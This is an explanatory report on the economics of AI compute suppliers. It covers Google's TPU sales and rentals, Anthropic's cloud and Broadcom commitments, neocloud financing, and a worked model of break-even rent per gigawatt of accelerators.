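# Selling accelerator capacity to AI labs or building frontier models: the economics of the compute supplier

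## What do compute suppliers and model developers each sell?

Companies that build advanced AI models need very large numbers of accelerators, which are chips made for the arithmetic those models use. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. Google designs its own, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. A compute supplier rents or sells accelerator capacity to others. It can also keep the capacity, build models on it and charge people to use them. Several of the largest technology companies do both, so they supply firms they compete with.

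The biggest outside customers are frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now owned by SpaceX). Google, Meta and SpaceX typically allocate compute to their own labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to supply them, and their cloud partners own virtually all the hardware the two labs use.

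The industry measures large amounts of computing capacity in gigawatts (billions of watts) of electrical power. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that one of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with its share of the surrounding equipment, uses roughly 2.1 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power about 480,000 of them.

### Training and inference

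A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with input text. Training sets the parameters. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each next token. Software then measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

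Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Nvidia's H100, which Epoch AI uses as its reference chip, has a theoretical peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need about 190 years to finish the run, while 10,000 of them running at 40% of peak would need two and a half weeks.

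Inference means running the finished model for users. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a tenth of a second on an H100 at the chip's rated speed. A billion such answers a day would use as many operations every 60 days as the entire training run. Real inference is much slower than the rated speed, because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates the answer. The model also doesn't fit on one chip, since it takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and a standard H100 holds 80. Developers therefore have little use for separate chips and want racks of accelerators with fast links between them.

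A lab can often use the same accelerators to serve customers and to develop its next model, so it can move capacity between the two. According to Epoch AI, most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training rather than to serving customers.

### The chain from chip designer to user

Chip designers are at the top of the chain. Nvidia designs GPUs, pays a factory to make them and sells the finished product. The factory, usually TSMC in Taiwan, charges per silicon wafer, whatever the chips later bring in. Nvidia often sells through server makers, who build the chips into complete machines and take a margin. Epoch AI, in a separate study of who owns AI chips, attributes around half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to five buyers: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

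Google designs its custom chip, the TPU, with Broadcom, an American chip company, and pays Broadcom for the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid $12–13 billion for them in 2025, out of about $90 billion in capital spending. Most of the rest went on things other than TPU chips, including buildings, networks and many Nvidia GPUs.

Accelerators need a building with cooling and a very large power connection. The building's owner charges rent, often under a lease that runs much longer than any chip will last. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, for example, reports a 20-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus of the data-centre company TeraWulf. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, own many of their buildings. Oracle leases instead, so the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on computing equipment.

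Cloud companies buy accelerators, keep them running and charge for access. They include the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle) and neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out accelerators. The basic unit of price is one accelerator for one hour. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental fell from about $3 in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024.

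The lab turns those hours into a product, selling subscriptions to a chatbot or coding tool and charging software developers per token for access to the model. Users' payments, along with investors' money, pay for everything further up the supply chain. A supplier with full data centres can therefore still have a problem if the lab doesn't attract customers.

Google holds nearly every position in this chain except chip manufacturing. It co-designs its TPU chips, owns data centres, runs a cloud, develops the Gemini models and sells them to the public. It can earn money from a TPU by renting it out or by using it to serve Gemini subscribers, but it can't do both with the same TPU at the same time.

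### Three ways to supply capacity

Suppliers most commonly rent out accelerators in their own clouds. They keep ownership of the hardware, so they bear the risk that it will be worth little when the contract ends. Large customers reserve capacity years ahead, often on take-or-pay terms, which oblige them to pay whether or not they use the machines. Anthropic's IPO filing shows that it must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The clouds still receive this money only as they deliver the capacity.

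Some large rentals are less firm. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, which Quartz (2026) totals at $45 billion over three years. But either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about three or four months' rent.

A supplier can instead sell complete systems for the customer's own site. It then collects its revenue early and avoids the risks of ownership, while the buyer has to find the building and the power, keep the machines busy and absorb their loss of value. Nvidia has always worked mainly this way, and Google started doing so recently. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business, told investors in September 2026 that Google both rents out TPUs and sells TPU systems for customers' data centres,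 with Anthropic among the buyers. Kurian also counted a cloud joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone as another outlet. This arrangement is something of a hybrid, since Google supplies the chips and the venture sells cloud computing.

In a hosting arrangement, a cloud offers a lab's model to its own business customers, runs it on its own accelerators and splits the proceeds with the lab. The accounts can be confusing because Anthropic and OpenAI have recorded these sales differently. Suppose a customer spends $100 on Anthropic's Claude through a cloud, and the computing costs $40. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and pays the $40. It also reportedly gives the cloud about half of the $60 gross margin, leaving each with $30. Under its arrangement with Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI would have booked only its 20% share of the same $100, or $20, and paid nothing for the computing.

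One lab would therefore report five times the other's revenue from the same customer spending but keep only 50% more, so their reported sales are not directly comparable. Since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their terms in April 2026, Epoch AI notes, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns by hosting its models. A lab may also have no operational control over the accelerators that host its models, in which case it cannot switch them to research when customer demand is low.

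### Capital spending, depreciation and margins

Suppose a supplier buys $100 million of accelerators and expects them to last five years. The $100 million is capital spending. The supplier pays it upfront, but accountants spread the cost evenly over the five years, and the resulting charge of $20 million a year is depreciation.

The supplier rents the machines out for $45 million a year and pays $10 million for power, space and upkeep. After subtracting these costs and the depreciation, it has $15 million left, a gross margin of 33%. Sales staff, administration and engineering cost another $6 million, leaving $9 million, an operating margin of 20%. The supplier must still pay interest and tax out of this, and interest matters a great deal to a company that bought its accelerators with borrowed money.

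In cash terms, the same business is $71 million down after the first year. It then takes in $29 million a year and reaches a surplus of $45 million after five years, which equals five years of operating profit at $9 million a year. A fast-growing supplier can therefore report healthy profits while burning cash for years, because it makes each new purchase before the old ones have paid for themselves.

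The useful life is a judgment that strongly affects the reported operating margin. If the supplier had assumed four years, depreciation would be $25 million and the operating margin 9%. With six years, the margin would be 27%. Cash flow before tax would be the same in each case, as long as the rent didn't change. Gross margin also depends on accounting choices. Some companies leave depreciation out of direct costs, which would make the gross margin in this example 78%.

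Meta's accounts show the effect of heavy spending. For the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion and costs of $51.6 billion. Its operating margin fell to 20%, from 40% a year earlier, because costs rose by 68% while revenue rose by 26%.

A lab that rents its hardware has little capital spending, however much hardware it uses. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies record the capital spending in their accounts, and they can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay.

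### Who stands where in December 2026

| Company | Capacity it supplies or buys | Its own models |
|---|---|---|
| **Suppliers without a frontier model** | | |
| CoreWeave | Rents GPUs to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | None |
| Oracle | Rents out Nvidia and AMD chips, with OpenAI as its anchor customer | None |
| **Suppliers that also build models** | | |
| Google | Rents out and sells TPUs, rents out GPUs, hosts Claude; also rents capacity from SpaceX | Gemini |
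| Microsoft | Rents to OpenAI and Anthropic and hosts both labs' models | MAI |
| Amazon | Rents to Anthropic, largely on Trainium, and hosts Claude | Nova |
| SpaceX | Rents GPUs to Anthropic and Google | Grok |
| Nvidia | Sells accelerators and complete systems | Nemotron, which anyone can download |
| **Developers that mostly buy** | | |
| OpenAI | Rents, principally from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | GPT |
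| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and CoreWeave; also buys TPU systems | Claude |
| **Developer that builds for itself** | | |
| Meta | Uses its own data centres and rents more from CoreWeave; has planned to sell spare capacity | Muse |

The companies in the middle group differ more than a table shows. Google and SpaceX have labs on Epoch AI's list of the largest frontier developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also train models but are not on the list. Other companies' models are a large part of Microsoft's business. It wants its Maia accelerators to cut the cost of running OpenAI's models as well as its own, IEEE ComSoc reports. SpaceX, by contrast, is renting out GPUs first bought for xAI's own training. Besides its Anthropic contract, it has one with Google worth $920 million a month, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud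 business*.

The labs are also moving gradually up the supply chain. OpenAI is designing an inference chip with Broadcom. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, found in the listing documents that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. For now, both companies remain overwhelmingly buyers of compute.

Meta is the hardest company to classify as a supplier or a developer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October 2025 that other firms had offered to buy computing capacity from Meta for more than it had paid. In May 2026 he said Meta was considering a cloud business. Bloomberg reported around the start of July that the company was building one to sell its excess capacity, and Gioino (2026) followed up the story in Fortune. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta was considering whether to charge developers for models it hosts, including its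 own Muse Spark, or rent out raw capacity as CoreWeave does. Later in July, Meta and Anthropic discussed a rental for a smaller sum than the SpaceX contract.

Meta has planned and discussed selling compute, but in July it still had no compute product that a business could compare with those of the established clouds, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions*. Meta was also buying capacity. In April it ordered a further $21 billion from CoreWeave, running to the end of 2032, on top of an earlier $14.2 billion agreement (Singh, 2026, *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal*). In October, when Meta set out to raise up to $95 billion by selling stock, *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) described its data centres as the infrastructure behind its own Muse models. It is unclear whether Meta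 has signed a first outside customer since the summer, so for now it belongs with the companies that build models on their own hardware.

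## How did Google turn the TPU into a product for other AI companies?

For the first few years, Google built TPUs only for its own use. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces the chip to 2013, when Google worked out that it would have to double its number of data centres to deploy AI at any scale. *TPUv7* dates the start of production to 2016, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026) dates it to 2015. Google Cloud began renting TPUs to outside customers in 2018, but Google still used most of them itself.

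Early TPUs weren't an obvious choice for a company building language models. Until 2023 Google's main AI workload was the recommendation models behind search and advertising, which do relatively little arithmetic per byte they fetch from memory. TPUs therefore had a lower peak speed and less memory than Nvidia's chips of the same period. Google also preferred to run its hardware conservatively to reduce breakdowns.

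Google changed the TPU's design once language models became dominant. A TPU is built around a grid of simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to their neighbours. For Trillium, the sixth generation, Google enlarged each grid from 128 by 128 units to 256 by 256, quadrupling the number of units. Trillium's peak speed was twice the previous chip's, on the same manufacturing process. Ironwood, the seventh generation, came within about 10% of Nvidia's GB200 on peak arithmetic and memory speed, though it reached customers about a year later. Google had also been linking TPUs within and across racks since 2017.

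By late 2025 Google could cite Gemini 3, then one of the best models available, as evidence of what TPUs could do, because it had trained the model entirely on them. Software was still a weak point. Google kept its best programming tools for internal use, so outsiders got worse results unless they did a lot of extra work. Anthropic could do that work because it employed compiler specialists from Google, and Patel and colleagues think this is partly why it became the first very large customer.

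Google then moved from renting TPUs to selling them. In April 2026 it introduced two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8t for training and the 8i for inference. According to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the 8t has three times the processing power of Ironwood. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that month that Google would consider selling TPUs to AI labs, financial trading firms and users of scientific supercomputing. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that the first systems reached customers' data centres between April and June. Alphabet didn't name the customers.

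Google sells the TPU as part of a larger system. Kurian, Google's cloud chief, told investors that this system combines hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking. Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, quotes him as saying that putting these systems in other companies' buildings widens the market Google can reach.

Google probably had a more practical reason too. Patel and colleagues identify electrical power as its main bottleneck and blame much of the problem on slow contracting. Google could take up to three years to sign an agreement with a new data-centre landlord after their first conversation. It can skip that step when a customer supplies its own building and power connection.

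### The Anthropic agreements

Anthropic had already used TPUs for several years when it announced a much larger order in October 2025. It said the order covered up to one million TPUs, was worth "tens of billions of dollars", and would bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. It did not say how many of the chips it would rent and how many it would install elsewhere.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Broadcom would sell Anthropic about 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, and that Google Cloud would rent it the other 600,000 for about $42 billion. Fluidstack, a neocloud, would install and test the purchased racks in buildings supplied by TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two companies that started out mining cryptocurrency.

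The Broadcom part works out at $25,000 per chip and the rental part at $70,000. The rental figure also covers the building, electricity, upkeep and Google's margin for the length of the contract, so the two aren't directly comparable. The $52 billion total is consistent with Anthropic's "tens of billions", and the rental part is consistent with the $49 billion growth in Google Cloud's backlog in the third quarter of 2025. But this is still an outside estimate, and later documents suggest that the Broadcom part has grown well beyond 400,000 chips or was larger from the start. Epoch AI found roughly $35 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic to lease. A gigawatt is only slightly less than the capacity Anthropic had expected from all one million chips.

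A second agreement followed on 6 April 2026. Anthropic (2026) described it as "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity, starting in 2027, and named both Google and Broadcom as partners. CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* quotes a Broadcom filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which states that Anthropic will get access to approximately 3.5 gigawatts "through Broadcom". That is almost twice OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that this is in addition to the gigawatt from the October deal. Broadcom separately committed to designing and supplying Google's future TPUs through 2031.

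Press reports have also put Anthropic's commitment to Google at $200 billion over five years, for five gigawatts. Anthropic's IPO filing is a better guide to the money, although its amounts don't line up neatly with the announcements:

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed or expects to pay for | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud hosting, with an unstated share on TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
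| Broadcom | Leases of TPU systems | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases |
| Google and other providers | Further TPU compute | $125–150 billion (Anthropic's estimate) | 2028 to 2031 |

The Google minimum is the figure Sean reports from the amended filing of 2 November. The first version, filed a week earlier, gave $114.5 billion. Google signed the hosting contract in March 2026, and the two companies kept amending it through October. The minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year.

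The reported $200 billion over five years would be $40 billion a year, so it can't refer to this contract alone. It might include some of the further TPU compute, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. For now, $121.3 billion is the most reliable figure for what Anthropic must pay Google, and the $200 billion is best treated as a report about a broader plan.

Parekh adds up the figures in the first version of the filing and gets roughly $400 billion tied to TPUs, about half of Anthropic's compute commitments at the time. That seems somewhat too high as a measure of firm TPU orders, because around a third of it is Anthropic's estimate of later spending and some of the hosting money may go to other chips or services.

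### How Broadcom finances the leases

The $161.2 billion of leases means that Anthropic mostly rents the Broadcom systems, where SemiAnalysis had expected a plain sale. An Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom a fee every quarter for the equipment. Under a separate agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Anthropic can cover those fees by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. (The match with SemiAnalysis's $42 billion for the rented chips seems to be a coincidence.)

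*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.31 billion after three. No cash changes hands when Anthropic draws on a note. Broadcom delivers the machines and receives a larger claim on Anthropic instead of that quarter's rent.

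This helps a lab that must pay for computing before earning the revenue it is supposed to produce. It also means Broadcom is lending its customer the money to pay Broadcom.

Google was also an early investor in Anthropic, and SemiAnalysis reports that it accepted a 15% cap on its ownership and no voting rights to get TPUs used outside Google. The exhibits to the IPO filing show that Google can make $30 billion of further funding depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out those targets and the price it pays for each pod of chips, so outsiders can't work out what it pays for a TPU after accounting for Google's investment. It is also unclear how much Google earns on systems that Anthropic gets through Broadcom.

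### Other customers and other clouds

Anthropic is by far the largest known outside customer, but Kurian told investors in October 2026 that Google Cloud had more than 100 "significant" TPU customers. These customers typically start by renting in Google's own cloud. He named AI labs, financial institutions and other businesses as sources of demand. On 9 November, Google added two more eighth-generation configurations at customers' request, one that protects sensitive data during processing and one for larger AI workloads, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026).

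The second prominent customer is Meta, which SemiAnalysis identified as a large TPU customer in early November 2025 and Parekh still counts as one a year later. Meta runs large data centres, so it could rent chips or install systems in its own buildings. It is unclear how its order divides between the two, or how much it has committed to spend.

OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025, then said it had no current plans to use them. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that it planned to buy some after all. The report relies on one person familiar with the matter and gives no financial terms. Parekh found some support for it in an OpenAI job advertisement for an engineer to lead the work of running its frontier models on TPUs, for both training and inference. OpenAI would be less likely to hire for that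 role if it only wanted leverage in negotiations with Nvidia, though advertising one job takes little commitment.

Google also reaches customers through other clouds, including Crux AI, its joint venture with Blackstone. Alphabet's quarterly report to regulators includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), about 3% of Alphabet's total backlog of $567.7 billion. Because Google holds a minority stake in Crux AI, the contract is weaker evidence of independent demand than one of the same size from an unaffiliated company would be.

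Oracle is a more surprising partner, because it competes with Google Cloud. It announced on 27 October 2026 that it would offer the TPU 8t and 8i from 2027, making it the first major cloud outside Google to do so. Oracle is reportedly buying the chips, and the users will be large customers of both companies. Parekh suspects that OpenAI is one of them, since Oracle already builds data centres for it, but neither Oracle nor Google has named the customers.

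### Why some neoclouds decline TPUs

Neoclouds ought to be natural buyers of TPUs, but many of the better-known ones have stayed with Nvidia. Fluidstack has adopted TPUs, and Google guarantees some of the rent it owes its landlords.

Patel and colleagues argue that Nvidia's investments in neoclouds and its control over their chip supply discourage them from installing TPUs. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, Nebius, Crusoe, Together, Lambda, Firmus and Nscale, and it decides how many of its newest chips each of them gets. A neocloud that installed TPUs would risk waiting longer for the Nvidia chips that bring in nearly all its revenue. Patel and colleagues even call rival chips "off limits" to these companies. This incentive isn't evidence that Nvidia has ever punished a neocloud for using them.

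The neoclouds' simpler explanation is that their customers want Nvidia chips. Nebius has estimated that 99% of its demand is for them. This is plausible because a typical neocloud customer has code written for Nvidia's software and lacks compiler engineers like Anthropic's to rewrite it. In late 2025, Google still hadn't published the source code for the TPU compiler or for the software that runs jobs across several groups of TPUs, which SemiAnalysis considered the main missing piece.

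But the 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Customers who want TPUs know that Nebius doesn't specialise in them and go to Google or Fluidstack, so Nebius would see little demand for TPUs even if overall demand were large. Software and Nvidia's allocations probably each partly explain the neoclouds' reluctance. If software is the obstacle, better tools should lead them to adopt TPUs over the next year or two, but if Nvidia's allocations are the obstacle, they won't do so until Nvidia's chips are no longer scarce.

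### What Google earned from TPUs in 2026

Google Cloud's revenue first included sales of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, when it was $24.8 billion, 82% more than a year earlier. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, told investors to expect "a relatively small portion" of the revenue from existing sales agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

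Constellation Research thought these first sales helped explain the jump in revenue, and described Alphabet as an emerging semiconductor vendor. But Ghoshal reports that, according to Ashkenazi, Alphabet had only begun to recognise a small amount of revenue from TPU orders.

Google Cloud's growth also suggests that hardware made up no more than half of its $24.8 billion in quarterly revenue. Growth of 82% implies revenue of about $13.6 billion in the same quarter of 2025, when Google sold no TPU systems for customers' data centres. If hardware had made up more than half of the $24.8 billion, revenue from the rest of the business would have fallen below $12.4 billion, during a year in which Google was short of capacity for its existing customers.

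Google Cloud's third quarter was stronger still, with revenue up 103%, from $15.2 billion to $30.7 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts operating income at $11.12 billion, compared with $3.59 billion a year earlier, so the operating margin rose from 24% to 36%. Kurian called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth, but said that the ordinary cloud platform brought in the vast majority of revenue and that growth without the system sales was "very, very strong".

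Alphabet didn't report system sales separately, Parekh notes. In August, Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecast that sales of TPU systems would rise from 0.3 gigawatts in the last six months of 2026 to 3.2 in 2027 and 4.2 in 2028. IEEE ComSoc reports that he put the revenue at $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, which works out to about $26 billion per gigawatt.

At that price, 0.3 gigawatts would bring in about $8 billion over the two quarters. If half of that capacity had arrived in the third quarter, system sales would have been $4 billion, or 13% of Google Cloud's revenue, and growth without them would have been 76% instead of 103%. The true share may well be lower, because Ashkenazi had said that deliveries would increase towards the end of the year. Either way, most of the growth came from renting out computers and selling cloud software and services, though hardware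 sales added a noticeable amount.

Google Cloud's backlog grew from $460 billion at the end of March to $514 billion in June and $561 billion in September, and its revenue grew too. The backlog includes TPU system sales, but most of it is for cloud services. Alphabet expects to turn more than 55% of the September figure into revenue within 24 months, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). That would be at least $308 billion, compared with $246 billion if Google Cloud repeated its third quarter eight times. Existing contracts alone would therefore keep revenue growing, provided that Google can deliver and its customers can pay.

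Hardware could become a much larger part of the business in 2027. The $84 billion Nowak expects would be about 44% of Google Cloud's revenue if its other revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, and less if that revenue keeps growing, as seems likely. Google may also sell fewer systems than he expects. Pichai said in July that sales would depend on how many TPUs Google needs to develop its own frontier models, which take priority.

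## How does a supplier make money on a gigawatt of accelerators?

A supplier that rents out accelerators has to recover their purchase price, plus a return, before they lose their value. It also has to pay for a building, electricity and upkeep. The equipment is by far the largest cost, so the rent depends mostly on how quickly the supplier must recover that cost and at what interest rate.

### The yearly payment on the equipment

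Money that arrives later is worth less than money today, because the supplier either pays interest while it waits or gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. At a yearly rate r, a payment due in t years is worth the payment divided by (1 + r)ᵗ today. The supplier breaks even on the equipment when all its future payments, plus whatever the hardware is worth at the end, add up to the purchase price in today's money. Solving for the yearly payment gives:

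A = [P − S / (1 + r)ⁿ] × r / [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ]

- A is the payment the supplier needs at the end of each year.
- P is the price of the equipment.
- S is the residual value, meaning what the equipment is worth after the last payment.
- r is the cost of capital, the average yearly return that lenders and shareholders require.
- n is the number of years over which customers pay.

Equipment for about one gigawatt might cost $35 billion, roughly the debt Epoch AI found for the purchase of Anthropic's leased TPU systems. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts what appears to be the same deal at about $36 billion. The $35 billion figure may be too high, because the debt pays for somewhat more than one gigawatt, or too low, because lenders rarely cover the whole price.

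With a cost of capital of 8%, five yearly payments and no residual value, the second half of the formula is 0.08 / (1 − 1/1.469), or 0.2505. Multiplying this by $35 billion gives a yearly payment of about $8.8 billion. In the first year, $2.8 billion of that is the return on capital and $6 billion repays part of the purchase price. In the fifth year the return is only $0.65 billion, because the supplier has recovered most of its money by then.

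### From the equipment to the rent

The rent also has to cover the running costs:

R = (A + B + E + M) / u

Here R is the break-even rent for a fully rented gigawatt, B, E and M are the yearly costs of the building, electricity and upkeep, and u is utilisation, the share of capacity that customers pay for.

The running costs in this example are round assumptions, not reported prices. The building costs $1.8 billion a year, and repairs, spare parts and staff cost $0.7 billion. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost about $0.6 billion at 7 cents each. With every machine rented, the supplier needs about $11.9 billion a year in rent. Nearly three quarters of this pays for the equipment and only 5% for electricity, so doubling the electricity price would raise the rent by about 5%.

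| Change to the example | Payment on equipment ($bn a year) | Break-even rent ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Equipment is worth 20% of its price after five years | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Equipment waits six months for its building | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| Cost of capital is 16% | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Customers pay for 80% of the capacity | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Customers pay for three years, with no residual value | 13.6 | 16.7 |

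Contract length matters most here. A supplier with a three-year contract can rarely charge $16.7 billion, so it has to bet that the machines can earn more in years four and five. Five years is the most common length for the large contracts that lenders finance, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, another SemiAnalysis study (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026).

Shorter contracts can still be very profitable while capacity is scarce. In mid-2026 Nishball and colleagues put the rent for Nvidia's GB300, the successor to the GB200, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4 on a six-year one. In their model, a neocloud that keeps renting on one-year terms earns about 41% a year on its investment, even though they assume that rents fall. Few lenders will finance this plan because no customer has committed to paying the later rents. Some neoclouds therefore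 ask one-year customers to pay up to the full contract value in advance, so that the customers in effect fund the hardware.

Take-or-pay terms protect utilisation only once the supplier has delivered. Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic include what Sean describes as a true-up, under which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered, and Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some GPU capacity it rents from others was running late. Broadcom has less certainty about its 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic, because Anthropic's use of that capacity depends on its continued commercial performance, according to Tom's Hardware's report on Broadcom's filing.

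The building is a longer commitment than the accelerators. Patel and colleagues estimate that an accelerator cluster earns revenue for four to five years, while a large data-centre lease runs for 15 or more and takes about eight years to pay back. In the example above, a supplier with a 15-year lease would still owe $18 billion in building rent when its five-year customer left. It would need to fill the building twice more, with new equipment each time.

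### How borrowing changes the return

Suppliers usually borrow to pay for a gigawatt. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders typically provide 70–80% of the price of the GPUs. Lenders want the project's cash after running costs to be at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due each year.

Suppose lenders provide 75% of the $35 billion at 7.25% over five years. The debt payments come to $6.4 billion a year. To satisfy the lenders, the project must earn $8.4 billion a year after running costs, which requires a rent of $11.5 billion. The owners put in the other $8.75 billion and receive $1.9 billion a year after the debt payments. If the equipment is worthless at the end, their return is a little over 3% a year. If it's worth 20% of its original price, their return is about 19%. The owners' profit therefore depends heavily on the equipment's residual value, while the lenders are paid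 in either case.

Some evidence suggests that residual values have been good so far. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors in August 2026 that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier, while the newest ones were reaching record prices. But those prices reflect a shortage, which may not last until 2031, when the owners in this example need a good price.

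The interest rate depends heavily on who has promised to pay the rent. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta, less than a percentage point above the yield on Meta's own bonds. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, whose repayment depends on CoreWeave alone, yielded about 10% at the time. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% would cut a neocloud's pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

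That gap then widened, and by November some CoreWeave bonds yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). CoreWeave said it wouldn't issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at those yields. It planned a loan tied to customer contracts instead, and early talks pointed to an interest rate of 7–7.5% (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It also expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. A prepayment works like an interest-free loan from the customer, though the price presumably reflects it.

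Anthropic's own promise to pay is worth something in between. Broadcom accepts notes in place of its chip rent, and those notes carry 9% interest. At that rate, the $35 billion of equipment would require $9 billion a year instead of $8.8 billion.

### Is $8 billion per gigawatt-year enough?

The reported $200 billion agreement between Google and Anthropic appears to be much cheaper than the example. Spread over five years and five gigawatts, it comes to $8 billion per gigawatt-year, which wouldn't cover the annual payment on $35 billion of equipment, let alone the building or power.

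This figure assumes that all five gigawatts run from the first day, which is very unlikely. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* says the deal starts in 2027, and Anthropic expects the capacity to only start coming online that year. If one gigawatt opened at the start of each year, Anthropic would get 15 gigawatt-years over the five years instead of 25, and the price would be $13.3 billion per gigawatt-year. If Google added capacity steadily and reached five gigawatts after two years, the price would be $10 billion per gigawatt-year.

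Anthropic's payments to all its suppliers follow a similar pattern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of at least $117 billion a year for the rest of that period, which makes sense if much of the capacity arrives later.

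Google also pays less for its equipment than the buyer in the example. IEEE ComSoc reports that Nowak, the Morgan Stanley analyst, assumed a 30% gross margin in his forecast of TPU system sales. At his 2027 price of $26.25 billion per gigawatt, the equipment would cost Google about $18.4 billion. Recovering that over five years at 8% takes $4.6 billion a year. With the same running costs as before, Google would break even at a rent of $7.7 billion a year, so even a flat $8 billion would leave it a small profit.

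It is also unclear what the $200 billion covers. Anthropic may get some of the five gigawatts through Broadcom. If so, it pays for those chips separately, and Google's share would mostly be hosting. The $8 billion is therefore better read as a low estimate of Google's rent than as a price another supplier would have to match.

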